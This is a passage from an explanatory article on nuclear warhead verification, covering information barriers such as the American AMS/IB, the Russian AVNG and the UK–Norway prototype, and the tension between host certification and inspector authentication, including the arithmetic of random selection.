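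These precautions come from engineering experience, not from a theory of what a barrier can achieve. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, point out that a perfect barrier would leave the inspector's estimate of the secret exactly as it was before the measurement. In their notation,

p(X | Y) = p(X)

where X is the secret and Y is what the display shows. But this holds only if the answer has nothing to do with the secret, and a useful answer usually does. A green light for mass rules out every value below 500 grams. They propose calculating how much an answer could reveal in the worst case, given anything the inspector might already believe, so that the parties can compare designs.

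### The demonstration at Los Alamos

The Russian delegation's viewing on 16 August 2000 was part of an event that White dates to 14–17 August. The abstract of *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* gives the date as August 2001, which is probably a mistake.

The Americans had two aims. They wanted to show that a machine could measure a classified component without revealing secrets, and to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a machine. The demonstration went as follows:

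1. The operators started the machine after the first visitors arrived, measured the background radiation and calibrated the detectors.
2. In the open mode, they measured two unclassified samples. One was a lopsided arrangement of plutonium metal plates with a high proportion of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide.
3. They switched to the secure mode and measured the weapon pit.
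4. They measured one of the unclassified samples again, this time in the secure mode. The Russians chose the oxide.
5. They showed that the machine shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.
6. They switched everything off and invited the visitors to inspect the equipment and question the experts.

The visitors could compare the lights with what they had been told about the two samples. The plates were expected to fail on isotopic ratio and symmetry, and the oxide was expected to fail the test for absence of oxide. Measuring the oxide in both modes let them check that the machine gave the same results with the doors closed. They had no comparable check on the pit, whose measurements remained secret.

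Certification was easier to achieve than authentication. White reports that the machine was certified for use at the American site, and that its builders documented it "as if it was to be authenticated by the Russian Federation". The Russians' visit was too short for a full authentication. In June 2001 Los Alamos drew up the *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (2001) for a version intended for the Russian plutonium store.

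A Russian visitor to an American demonstration reportedly said the test proved only that the Americans had a green light connected to a battery. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist who works on warhead verification, recalled the remark in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. The account is second-hand, and the article does not identify the speaker. It dates the visit only to the early 2000s and does not name the machine, but its description of the machine fits the AMS/IB.

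Taken literally, the joke is unfair to the AMS/IB, because a light wired to a battery would also have turned green for the oxide. But Glaser's underlying objection is that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the site can make the light turn green whenever it likes. The test samples do not rule this out. Tolk warns that performance tests will not find a hidden switch, because the switch exists to let the machine behave correctly during tests. American and Russian designers later conceded much of the point. In *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2010) accept that red and green lights alone give an inspector little confidence, and rely on the open mode and joint design to provide more.

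### Later American systems

The Next Generation Attribute Measurement System was a test of whether off-the-shelf products would be easier to trust. Its designers argued that a manufacturer with no stake in the inspection was less likely to have tampered with its products, especially if the buyer was anonymous. They also argued that users around the world had already tested these products. The system measured isotopic ratio, mass and age using a single computer running Microsoft Windows XP Embedded. A script simulated keyboard and mouse input to operate two commercial analysis programs.

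White concludes that commercial products made the machine easier to build but harder to authenticate. Its software loaded from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, while each computer in the AMS/IB ran from an image small enough to fit on a floppy disk. An inspector would have had hundreds of times as much code to check, much of it for functions the machine never used. Manufacturers also rarely publish the designs of their products.

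The designers simplified the part that turned measurements into yes-or-no answers by replacing the general-purpose computer the AMS/IB had used for this with an 8-bit microcontroller, a very basic single-chip computer. They also replaced the battery-powered clock with two weak radioactive sources attached to the germanium detector. One source decays much faster than the other, so the machine can work out the date from their relative strengths. This avoids a battery, which would have kept part of the machine powered after a shutdown.

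The Third Generation system was also meant to make authentication more rigorous, but White's review describes its aims and not its construction.

A later project showed how much an improvised barrier can leave out. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory adapted a portable commercial neutron detector for a joint exercise with Britain in 2011 and for measurement campaigns in 2013 and 2014. In full barrier mode, the screen showed only whether the mass was above or below a threshold. But *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (Kerr, Decman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the laptop kept a file of the neutron data after each measurement, and that the developers had left certification and authentication for later. In 2013 the mass estimates were about 30 per cent too high. The team was able to correct them because it knew the true mass, which an inspector measuring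 a secret object would not know.

### AVNG, the Russian-built system

The Russian system, AVNG, grew out of the Trilateral Initiative. American, Russian and IAEA experts provisionally agreed on its requirements, and the United States paid for it under a contract signed in November 2001. The Russian nuclear weapons institute VNIIEF built it in Sarov, with help from Los Alamos and Livermore. AVNG kept the Trilateral Initiative's three attributes and set the mass threshold at two kilograms.

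VNIIEF put the equipment in a shielded room about 3.7 metres long instead of a cabinet. One computer made the measurements and another ran the control panel and the security sensors. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) describes how a relay physically broke the connection between the two computers during a measurement. The measuring computer compared its results with the thresholds and deleted the data before it reconnected the line and sent its answers. As in the AMS/IB, it received no information about whether the object was secret.

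According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the Russians relied more on software to control access to information than the Americans had. The AMS/IB used switches and relays to identify an unclassified container. The AVNG used optical sensors to detect two grooves cut into the container, and they sent the result to the control computer. That computer also prevented an operator from measuring an object before completing the background and calibration runs. The host's engineers therefore had more code to examine before they could be sure that nothing would leak.

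It is not clear who in Russia certified that the machine would not leak secrets. White describes the machine as certified, as does *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), but neither names the certifier. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) mentions only "certification authorities". Russia's metrology agency certified the plutonium samples used to test the machine, according to *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Bulatov and colleagues, 2010), but that is separate from certifying the machine itself.

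The project took almost eight years. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, blames some of the delay on staff turnover, budgets and policy makers. The two teams met twice a year in the early stages and spoke by telephone every month, but Luke thought they should have communicated more. The teams assumed from the start that all three measurements needed protection, which helped because the Russians did not have to explain to the Americans which facts were secret or why.

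VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, connected to the operators by telephone, and watched each morning's work on video in the afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, they gave the operators unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. They also asked the operators to wave at particular moments and chose one of the samples for measurement.

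Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, list measurements of three samples of plutonium oxide, which should have produced these lights:

| Sample | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

They report the correct pattern every time, including for a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. A fourth plutonium sample would have been a harder test because its mass (2,006 grams) and ratio (0.107) were both close to the thresholds, but it does not appear in the list of measurements.

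On the last day the operators filled in a groove on one container so that the machine would treat its contents as secret. They removed the external monitor and measured the container. They then opened doors at the wrong time, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the main circuit breaker. The computers shut down in a controlled way and cut the power, as designed.

The Americans knew the design well and had seen the test results, which made the video easier to interpret. They also had evidence about the samples, which a separate Russian institute had measured and sealed. American experts had checked the institute's data, and the operators inspected the seals on camera. But the Americans never examined the machine in person during the demonstration, and it did not measure a real classified object. Thron and colleagues conclude that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence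 and has to rely on many partial checks.

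## Certifying and authenticating the same machine

An information barrier that protects the host better leaves the inspector with less evidence. *Information barriers and authentication*, a Los Alamos paper from 2001, therefore advises designers to work on authentication throughout development. Designers who follow that advice still face a conflict between certification and authentication.

### Why the two tasks conflict

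MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, consider it relatively straightforward to protect the host's secrets or to assure the inspector of the result, if only one is required. To protect only its secrets, the host could build the machine itself, keep it in a guarded room and never let a foreigner touch it. If only the result mattered, the inspector could bring a machine from their own country, stay beside it during the visit and take it back to a laboratory afterwards.

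The difficulty is deciding who inspects the machine last. After the host's engineers certify it, the inspectors borrow it for a private examination. They could have added a memory chip, so the host checks it again. The host's engineers could then have added a hidden switch, so the inspectors want it back. Each check invalidates the one before it, and MacArthur and colleagues expect both parties to insist on "the last private inspection".

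Checking the machine together would help, but some of the most informative tests destroy what they examine, such as cutting open a chip to see whether it matches its design. Tolk notes that equipment sent to a laboratory for this kind of testing never returns to service.

Inspectors would learn most by examining the machine right after it measured the warhead, because that machine produced the answer they have to rely on. But the host will not release it at that point. A machine like the AMS/IB should lose all its data when the power goes off, but if it didn't, releasing it could reveal a warhead design. Tolk therefore rules out removing equipment for examination once it has measured a secret object. Inspectors have to examine the machine beforehand or examine a different copy.

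The parties also start from unequal positions. The host demands total confidence that nothing will leak, while the usual American definition of authentication requires only "appropriate" confidence in the result. The machine is in the host's building, guarded by the host's staff, and MacArthur and colleagues describe maintaining a chain of custody there as extremely difficult for the inspector.

### Who supplies the machine

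Either party can supply the equipment, or they can build it together. Who made it matters less than which party last had sole control of it, and Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* classifies equipment as "host-provided" or "monitor-provided" on that basis. An ordinary commercial detector counts as host-provided if the host buys it and sets it up before the inspectors arrive.

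In the IAEA's safeguards inspections, which check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, the agency usually designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host can then certify it. The host has less to lose in these inspections than it would with a warhead. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) write in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that safeguards protect sensitive information mainly to prevent the theft of intellectual property, such as the design of an industrial process, and not to protect national security. A host that allowed a foreign machine near a warhead would probably refuse to let it leave, so the inspector might have to leave behind every machine it used.

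In June 2022, the Quad partnership of Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States tried inspector-supplied equipment at a weapons site, the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of the three European partners provided the device for a hypothetical disarmament inspection with realistic restrictions. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) explains that the partners wanted to satisfy the plant's certification requirements and see how its procedures affected the inspectors' confidence in the hardware, software and data.

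The trial took place at a working weapons plant under real certification rules, which a laboratory exercise cannot fully reproduce. But it was an easier case than a warhead measurement between rivals. The device was a wired Chain of Custody Item Monitor, which keeps watch on an item, so it had much less to leak than a detector recording a warhead's spectrum. Sandia had developed it, so the American hosts were certifying an American design. All four countries were also on friendly terms.

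The AMS/IB, which the Americans built and the Russians saw only briefly, was host-supplied equipment. MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that the inspector's opportunity to authenticate such equipment is "often very constrained".

Joint construction is meant to avoid giving either party this advantage. The AVNG came closer to it than the AMS/IB did, but MacArthur and colleagues say the AVNG explored some of the issues of joint development without being a true case of it. British and Norwegian engineers designed a barrier together as part of research that Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) reported to that year's NPT review conference. Brotz mentions that each party could also bring some of the components and assemble the machine with the other.

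Under Brotz's definition, even a jointly built machine becomes host-provided if it spends one night in the host's locked room without an intact seal from the inspector, because the host is then the last party to have had it alone.

### The six-step procedure

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for the host to have the last private access to the machine that measures the warhead, while the inspector has unlimited private access to identical copies. It has six steps:

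1. **Joint development.** The parties design the machine together and cooperate as far as possible in building and testing it. Each keeps an identical reference copy, called a "gold copy".
2. **Host certification.** The host examines several finished copies until it is satisfied that none of them will leak secrets.
3. **Random selection.** The inspector picks one certified copy to measure the warhead and at least one more to take home. Any left over go into storage as spares under both parties' seals.
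4. **Off-site examination.** At home, the inspector's engineers can subject their copy to any test they like, including taking it apart.
5. **Joint functional testing.** Shortly before the inspection, the parties test the selected machine together at the host's site.
6. **Use.** The machine measures the warhead.

The host's confidence comes from the first two steps, because the inspector can only choose among copies that the host has already certified. The inspector's confidence comes from joint development, random selection, the examination at home and the functional test. Neither party has to give the other a machine that has measured a secret object.

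The host and the inspector disagree over access but want much the same design, which makes joint development easier. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, such as simplicity, minimal functions and complete documentation, and ten of them serve both parties. Two matter only to the host, which wants a machine that reveals nothing when it breaks and holds no secrets when it is off. Two matter mainly to the inspector, who wants protection against unauthorised access and cases that show signs of tampering. Neither party will accept a "black box" from the other, meaning any part of the design it does not fully understand.

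Brotz suggests that both parties check the design at each stage of its development. They first agree on a list of everything the machine may do. An engineer then draws a circuit diagram, and both parties check that it performs every function on the agreed list and no others. Next, they check the list of electrical connections against the diagram it was derived from, the circuit board layout against that list of connections, and so on to the finished machine. Some checks are simple, such as having a computer compare the program in the machine with the approved copy bit by bit. It is much harder to show that a program does only what the agreed list allows, and Brotz says that many of the tools for such comparisons are still being researched or do not exist. Brotz proposes testing the tools themselves by having one organisation secretly alter designs and another look for the alterations.

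The procedure also relies on two overlapping chains of custody. The host has to control the selected machine from certification until the inspection, or it can no longer be sure that the machine is safe. The inspector has to watch the same machine from selection onward, or the host could replace it with an altered one. The inspector also has to protect the copy it is taking home until it arrives. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) warns that this is particularly hard if the machine is large and the host's facility is far from the border.

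### What random selection achieves

The value of random selection can be calculated. Suppose the host presents n copies and has secretly altered k of them. The inspector picks one copy for use and m others to take apart, and the examination always reveals an alteration. The probability that the inspection uses an altered copy and the inspector finds nothing is

P = (k/n) × C(n − k, m) / C(n − 1, m)

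where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The first factor is the chance that the copy picked for use is an altered one. That leaves n − 1 copies, of which n − k are genuine, and the second factor is the chance that the inspector takes only genuine ones home.

With ten copies, of which the inspector takes four apart, the results are:

| Copies altered | Altered copy used, nothing found | Alteration found | Genuine copy used, nothing found |
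|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% |

The host has its best chance of success, about one in nine, if it alters two copies, but it is then six times as likely to be caught as to succeed. If it alters one copy, its chance of success is only slightly lower and it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed, so a cautious host that wanted to cheat would alter just one.

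A single altered copy has a 10 per cent chance of being the one used in the inspection, in which case the cheating succeeds. Taking more copies apart does not reduce that chance, because the inspector takes home only the copies that were not used. Examining nine copies instead of four does raise the chance of catching the host from 40 to 90 per cent. The cheating becomes less likely to succeed only if the host supplies more copies. With 20, a single altered copy has a 5 per cent chance of being the one used.

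The last column of the table is less reassuring than it looks because, when one copy has been altered, it ends up among the five spares half the time. If the first machine breaks down and the parties replace it with a spare without a fresh selection and examination, they may put the altered copy into service.

The inspector may also discover the alteration too late. In *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, the examination at home happens at a later date, and by then the machine may already have passed a dummy as a real warhead. The prospect of being caught later will still deter a host that fears the consequences, but it may not deter one that only needs to pass the immediate inspection.

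These figures assume that the examination always reveals an alteration. If it never does, the host can alter all ten copies, the inspection is certain to use an altered one, and random selection gives no protection. Suppose each examination has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the alteration, independently of the others. A host that alters every copy will escape detection in four examinations about 66 per cent of the time, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. The host's actual chance of escaping detection would be higher, because the examinations would not be independent, and an X-ray machine that cannot show the alteration in the first copy probably will not show it in the fourth.

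So the value of the procedure depends on how much a good laboratory can find, and published opinions on that differ. The 2010 paper says that engineers with enough time and access can completely reverse-engineer the hardware and software, so complexity matters less once a part is small enough to ship home. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, disagree about modern chips. They say that current techniques cannot confirm that such a chip contains no undeclared circuits. It may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. If they are right, the host can hide an alteration in every copy of a complex chip, and the inspector would gain little by taking more copies home.

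Cost also limits random selection, because large neutron counters are expensive and building ten in order to dismantle four is hard to justify. The 2010 paper suggests assembling the machine from small modules and selecting among those. Its example is a neutron detector made of six separate polyethylene slabs, with a germanium detector underneath. But the modules must not be too small, because small items are easier to lose or swap. In their later paper, MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection becomes cumbersome and expensive when carried to extremes, and that people often invoke it without understanding the practical details well.

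### Testing the machine at the host's site

The functional test is the inspector's last chance to check the machine that will measure the warhead. The traditional method is to have an instrument measure a radioactive source whose contents are unknown to its designer and not stored in the instrument, and see whether the result is right. This is difficult with an information barrier, because the machine is built to measure kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can't bring with them. The material has to belong to the host and stay in the host's facility.

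MacArthur and colleagues think the parties could, with difficulty, create test samples that the host owns and the inspector trusts. The sealed plutonium samples in the AVNG demonstration were somewhat similar. But a host that knows which sample is in the machine also knows which lights should come on, and could use a hidden switch to turn them on. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how an inspector could put a sample into the machine without the host knowing which one it was.

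They suggest a pulse generator as an alternative. It would feed the electronics artificial signals that imitate the gamma rays and neutrons from different objects, so the inspector could test many cases without plutonium. But it could not test the detectors, which a host could tamper with. As far as MacArthur and colleagues knew in 2012, nobody had examined either method in detail or published a comprehensive study of which tests a host would allow.

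According to Mayhew and colleagues, inspection protocols in arms control generally follow the principle that "everything not explicitly allowed is banned". An inspector with a new idea for a test probably cannot try it until the governments agree to it.

Inspectors can still make a test less predictable. In the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* on two Sandia radiation detectors, Marleau (2025) describes a procedure that uses a calibrated neutron source kept in the joint custody of both parties. The inspectors choose the distance between the source and the detector, and the host places the source. The machine counts neutrons for a set time, and the inspectors compare the total with the expected number. In a hypothetical example, a source that produces 40,000 counts at one metre should produce about 10,000 at two metres, ignoring neutrons that bounce off the walls. Random variation would be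 about 100 counts, so the inspectors would notice a total of 11,000.

This test would expose a broken detector or a counter that always shows the same number, but not a hidden switch that the host leaves off until the real measurement. It also gives the host a reason to cooperate, since a failed test would stop the inspection before the host could get credit for its warhead.

### Blind purchase, reciprocity and the veto

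Buying parts anonymously reduces the chance that somebody has altered them before they arrive. Tolk calls such purchases "blind buys" and recommends them for hardware and software, including the compilers that turn readable source code into the program a computer runs. A doctored compiler could add a hidden function to a program whose source code was clean. Tolk also suggests buying enough processors and memory chips at the start to last the whole inspection regime, preferably from a single production lot, so that examining some of them gives better evidence about the rest.

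A blind purchase protects a part only until the buyer receives it. Whether the host or the inspector buys the chips, the other side still has to worry about what the buyer did with them afterwards. The parties could buy the parts together and seal them immediately, but they would then be relying on the seals. Ready-made products also include functions that the inspection does not need, as the designers of the Next Generation system found.

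Reciprocity also restrains the host. If the United States inspects Russian warheads in March and Russia inspects American warheads in June, Russia can expect the same treatment if it obstructs the Americans. MacArthur and colleagues believe this will discourage a host from taking unnecessary advantage of its position. It should work best against visible obstruction, such as refusing a reasonable test. It does much less to deter a hidden switch, because the other side cannot retaliate for something it has not noticed.

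Reciprocity also disappears if one party has no warheads. Brotz notes that a multilateral treaty might include inspectors whose countries never act as hosts. If Norway inspected Britain's warheads, for example, Britain would have none to inspect in return.

Each party can also veto the machine's design. MacArthur and colleagues argue that this gives the inspector's needs the same weight as the host's, because a machine that satisfies only the host will never be used. A veto is a strong bargaining tool if both governments badly want the inspections, but the inspector's veto puts no pressure on a host that would be just as happy without them.

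### The assumption that both parties want the treaty

MacArthur and colleagues explicitly assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, and they treat a treaty without that commitment as outside the scope of their paper. Each party may act in its own interests, but it must recognise that the agreement will fail unless the other party is satisfied too. Inspections remain necessary under this assumption, because a state might want a treaty for the limits it places on a rival, design the machine in good faith, and still be tempted to keep a few warheads. Random selection and off-site examination are useful against such a state, but much less so against one that has lost interest in the treaty, because it can stop the inspections.

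Even allies who wanted to cooperate have quarrelled over authentication. In 2010 and 2011 the United States and Britain held an exercise in which they played two fictional nuclear-armed countries, Tachonia and Avalonia. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two countries negotiated which measuring and chain-of-custody equipment to use, and then the detailed procedures for using it.

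The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* quotes an account of what went wrong between the inspectors and the host team. The inspectors did not expect to have to explain why they wanted a particular test or had rejected a piece of equipment. The host team expected an equal part in the authentication and kept asking for reasons, which the inspectors found "intrusive and controlling". When the inspectors refused to give them, the hosts began to doubt that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

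The host team reasonably worried that inspectors who carry out authentication badly may wrongly conclude that a machine is faulty and refuse to verify an honest declaration. The six-step procedure leaves the host exposed to this risk because the off-site examination takes place in the inspector's own laboratory. If the inspector reported finding an extra chip, the host could not independently tell whether the chip had been there when the machine left. The procedure has no step for resolving such a dispute. The two parties could open a jointly sealed spare together, although a genuine spare would not prove that every other copy had been genuine.

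An accusation of this kind could damage the treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the treaty's commission failed to resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that parties should raise such concerns early and, where possible, in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public.

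### Attempts since 2025

As Mayhew and colleagues noted in April 2026, no nuclear treaty has yet implemented verification focused on warheads, so no system has had to satisfy both parties to such a treaty. In the AMS/IB and AVNG demonstrations, the host could certify its machine, but the inspecting party had only partial evidence that the results were true. Recent projects have tried to reduce what the parties need to check.

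One approach is to keep secret data out of the instrument so that inspectors can examine it freely. Some earlier designs required the host to load a secret template into the machine. Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, explained in the lab's *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* that this puts the template, the loading and the detector off limits to the inspector, who then finds it difficult to trust the result.

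Marleau's team built two instruments that compare a pair of objects directly. CONFIDANTE counts neutrons and COGNIZANT counts gamma rays. The objects stand on opposite sides of a detector surrounded by a rotating mask whose two halves have inverse patterns. When the mask blocks part of the radiation from one object, it lets through the corresponding part from the other. If the objects are identical, the total count stays constant as the mask turns, apart from random variation. One of the objects still has to be a warhead that the inspector already trusts.

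In Marleau's procedure, inspectors open the machine under the host's supervision and examine the detector, electronics, motor and mask. They then run the test with the neutron source and set one alarm for a count that is too low and another for one that is too high. The host turns the mask to a position of its choice, the inspectors start the count, and the two sides repeat this for an agreed number of positions. There is less to check than in earlier versions because a simple counter replaces their digital recorders and computers.

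But during the real measurement, the inspectors see only whether an alarm has gone off, not the counts. They set the alarm limits themselves, but they still have to trust that the alarms work. Marleau also acknowledges that small fluctuations could reveal some design information if someone saved the data from many repeated measurements. The host therefore has a reason to limit what inspectors record, even when they are free to open the machine.

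In August 2025 the team took both instruments to Pantex and measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which contained the nuclear part of a weapon design without the high explosives or electrical components. Marleau reports that the instruments could both confirm a match and detect a difference. The plan allowed the team to measure one object twice to create a matching pair if Pantex could not provide two identical objects. An American laboratory carried out the work at an American plant, so the results are evidence of how well the instruments perform, but not of whether a rival would accept them.

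To make the electronics easier to examine, Kowitt and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, built an information barrier from about 500 separate analogue components, each large enough to X-ray, test or cut open. Only 15 of these components handle the raw detector signals that might contain secrets, so the host can focus its certification on them. In a trial with uranium plates, the machine distinguished highly enriched from depleted uranium.

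Simpler parts make off-site examination more informative because they give an inspector a realistic chance of finding an altered component. They do not determine which party has access last, and Kowitt and colleagues say that somebody could still substitute a malicious part in the factory or during shipping. Kowitt and colleagues have not defined a certification protocol, including how many parts to destroy in testing or how often to recertify the machine. They also have not addressed how to authenticate the detector, the high-voltage supply, the cables or the connection to the neutron generator. They expect the parties to negotiate where the components come from as part of a treaty.

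The United Nations expects a group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification to begin work in 2027. Mayhew and colleagues describe a way to postpone the dispute by tracking declared warheads between storage, maintenance and deployment without measuring them. One such scheme, the Warhead Passport, would use seals and sensors to show whether an item had left the sites named in the treaty. Nuclear-armed states may accept tracking more readily than measurement, because no detector records a warhead's secrets. But tracking alone would not show that a host had dismantled a warhead, or that the object in a sealed container was a warhead.

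## Designing the machine together: the UK–Norway Initiative

The Russian-built AVNG involved two countries that each had warheads and secrets to protect. In 2007 British and Norwegian engineers began designing an information barrier together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and its engineers could not lawfully learn how British ones work. They wanted to know whether both sides would find a jointly designed machine easier to trust, and how much a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country had dismantled warheads.

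### Why the two countries worked together

In 1998 a British defence review promised to develop ways of verifying cuts in nuclear weapons. According to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the British warhead laboratory, studied the problem for 18 months, then measured the radiation from retired Chevaline warheads at each stage of dismantlement. They began working with American colleagues in 2000, though the two governments kept this quiet until President Obama's second term.

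At the 2005 NPT review conference, Britain offered to share this kind of research with other states. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the British Ministry of Defence and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation specialising in verification, started an exchange in late 2006. Four Norwegian research bodies met AWE in early 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) says the Norwegians particularly wanted to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could increase confidence in the disarmament of a state that had them. The partners decided to begin with the dismantlement of a single warhead, which Hoibraten (2011) says they considered the "easiest" task.

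The British government also had a political motive. In March 2007 it asked parliament to approve keeping nuclear weapons and replacing the submarines that carry them, and more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against the plan. Plant argues that research on verification gave the party's leaders something to offer these sceptics. He does not think this was the whole explanation, because the ministers in charge were not hardliners and seem to have found the decision difficult.

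### Keeping weapon secrets out of the project

Both governments assessed their duties under Articles I and II of the NPT before the work began and throughout it. For the first practice inspections, held in Norway, they swapped roles. British experts played the inspectors, and Norwegians, who had no real warhead secrets to reveal, played the nuclear-armed host. The partners invented a weapons laboratory from generic parts that any such site might have, so that nobody had to describe a real one.

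The imaginary weapon contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that plays no part in a warhead's nuclear core. The first version of the information barrier was designed to detect cobalt-60. According to a UK government account of the programme, this substitute allowed the engineers to discuss every technical problem freely.

The partners later moved on to plutonium but kept the rule that nobody would discuss or use information that could help spread nuclear weapons, "either explicitly or tacitly". Tacit disclosure is harder to avoid. If a British engineer rejected a proposed threshold without giving a reason, a Norwegian colleague might still guess something about British warheads. Plant recalls that outsiders questioned whether the project could leak information, that neither side knew how the other worked, and that security concerns affected everything they did.

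### The cobalt prototype

The engineers agreed on one design and built it twice, once at AWE and once in Norway. Each machine had a germanium detector and a battery-powered electronic unit light enough to carry. The unit recorded the energies of the gamma rays and compared them with those expected from cobalt-60. It then turned on a green light if it found the declared material, or a red light if it found too little or none, and immediately deleted the data.

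Cobalt-60 was much easier to measure than plutonium because it emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, while many of plutonium's peaks overlap. Plant calls the result "a very simple information barrier", but it gave both teams a complete machine to take apart and discuss.

The electronics consisted of separate modules made from standard commercial parts. Before a measurement, an inspector could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After a measurement, inspectors could potentially examine every module except the one that had processed the data. This narrows the dispute over who has last access to the equipment to a single module, but does not settle it, because that module controls which light comes on and so is the most useful place for a hidden switch.

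### The plutonium prototype and its two programs

After 2010 the engineers extended the machine to detect plutonium and test whether it was weapons-grade. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a test that estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and gives a pass if it is above an agreed threshold. The American and Russian systems used the inverse ratio, so their limit of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of 10 here. The British–Norwegian machine did not test mass. In the 2009 exercise the host had declared nothing about mass, so the inspectors had no figure to check.

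The processor was an ATmega 2560, an 8-bit microcontroller with only 256 kilobytes of program memory. An inspector therefore has far less code to read than in the American Next Generation system, and there is less room to hide anything.

The engineers wrote the program twice, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Both versions carried out the same calculations:

- One was in Ada, a high-level language whose statements a trained reader can follow fairly easily. An inspector who has checked the Ada text must also be sure that the compiler added nothing to the binary code that the processor runs.
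- The other was in assembly code, in which each line corresponds closely to one instruction for the processor. A much simpler program, an assembler, turns it into binary code. An inspector can match the text to the binary code more directly, but the text is longer and its purpose is harder to see.

The 2015 paper does not say which version was easier to authenticate. It said detailed technical reports would follow, and in 2016 the partners put the complete designs, the code, performance data and studies of software authentication on a public website. Experts from any country could then look for mistakes. A host planning to cheat could also study the method in advance, so the machine's reliability could not depend on keeping the method secret.

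### Tests on real plutonium

In autumn 2012 the partners took the machine to a licensed nuclear site at Dounreay, in the north of Scotland. They measured plutonium samples of several hundred grams each, with a range of isotopic ratios, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, were present. Based on the results, they revised the machine's analysis to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested the new version on internationally recognised standard samples, whose composition other laboratories had established.

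The partners used these measurements to estimate how often the machine would give a false pass or a false fail in a laboratory. The 2015 paper does not give these rates. It gives more weight to how an inspector should interpret a green or red light without knowing the true ratio.

Norwegian scientists later looked for weaknesses in the published method. In *Investigating the method of UK*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) reanalysed gamma-ray data that the partners had collected from plutonium samples while developing the machine. In preliminary results, they found a few discrepancies in how the program fits the peaks in the spectrum. They also concluded that the program's designers had paid too little attention to background radiation.

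The program has to subtract background counts from each peak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector records 1,000 counts around the plutonium-240 peak and 600 of them are background. If the program subtracts only 540, it will calculate a peak of 460 counts instead of 400. The calculated ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 will then be about 13 per cent too low, and a genuine object near the threshold may fail. Subtracting too much raises the ratio and could let through plutonium that is not weapons-grade. Reistad and colleagues also examined whether someone could deliberately distort the result with other radioactive sources.

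Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the method on used reactor fuel. The fuel's many other radioactive substances and higher background made this a demanding test of the peak fitting. They also analysed the data with PC-FRAM, an established program for measuring isotopic composition. The two methods agreed well overall, but some results differed, partly because of radiation from the other substances. The agreement suggests that the basic calculation is sound, but the differences matter for security because a host that controls the site could place such substances near the detector.

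### The practice inspections of 2008 and 2009

The exercises used a made-up treaty between Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. Torland had declared that it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. In December 2008 the British team, playing Luvania, visited the site to learn its layout and agree on procedures. They returned in June 2009 to follow the bomb through several days of dismantlement.

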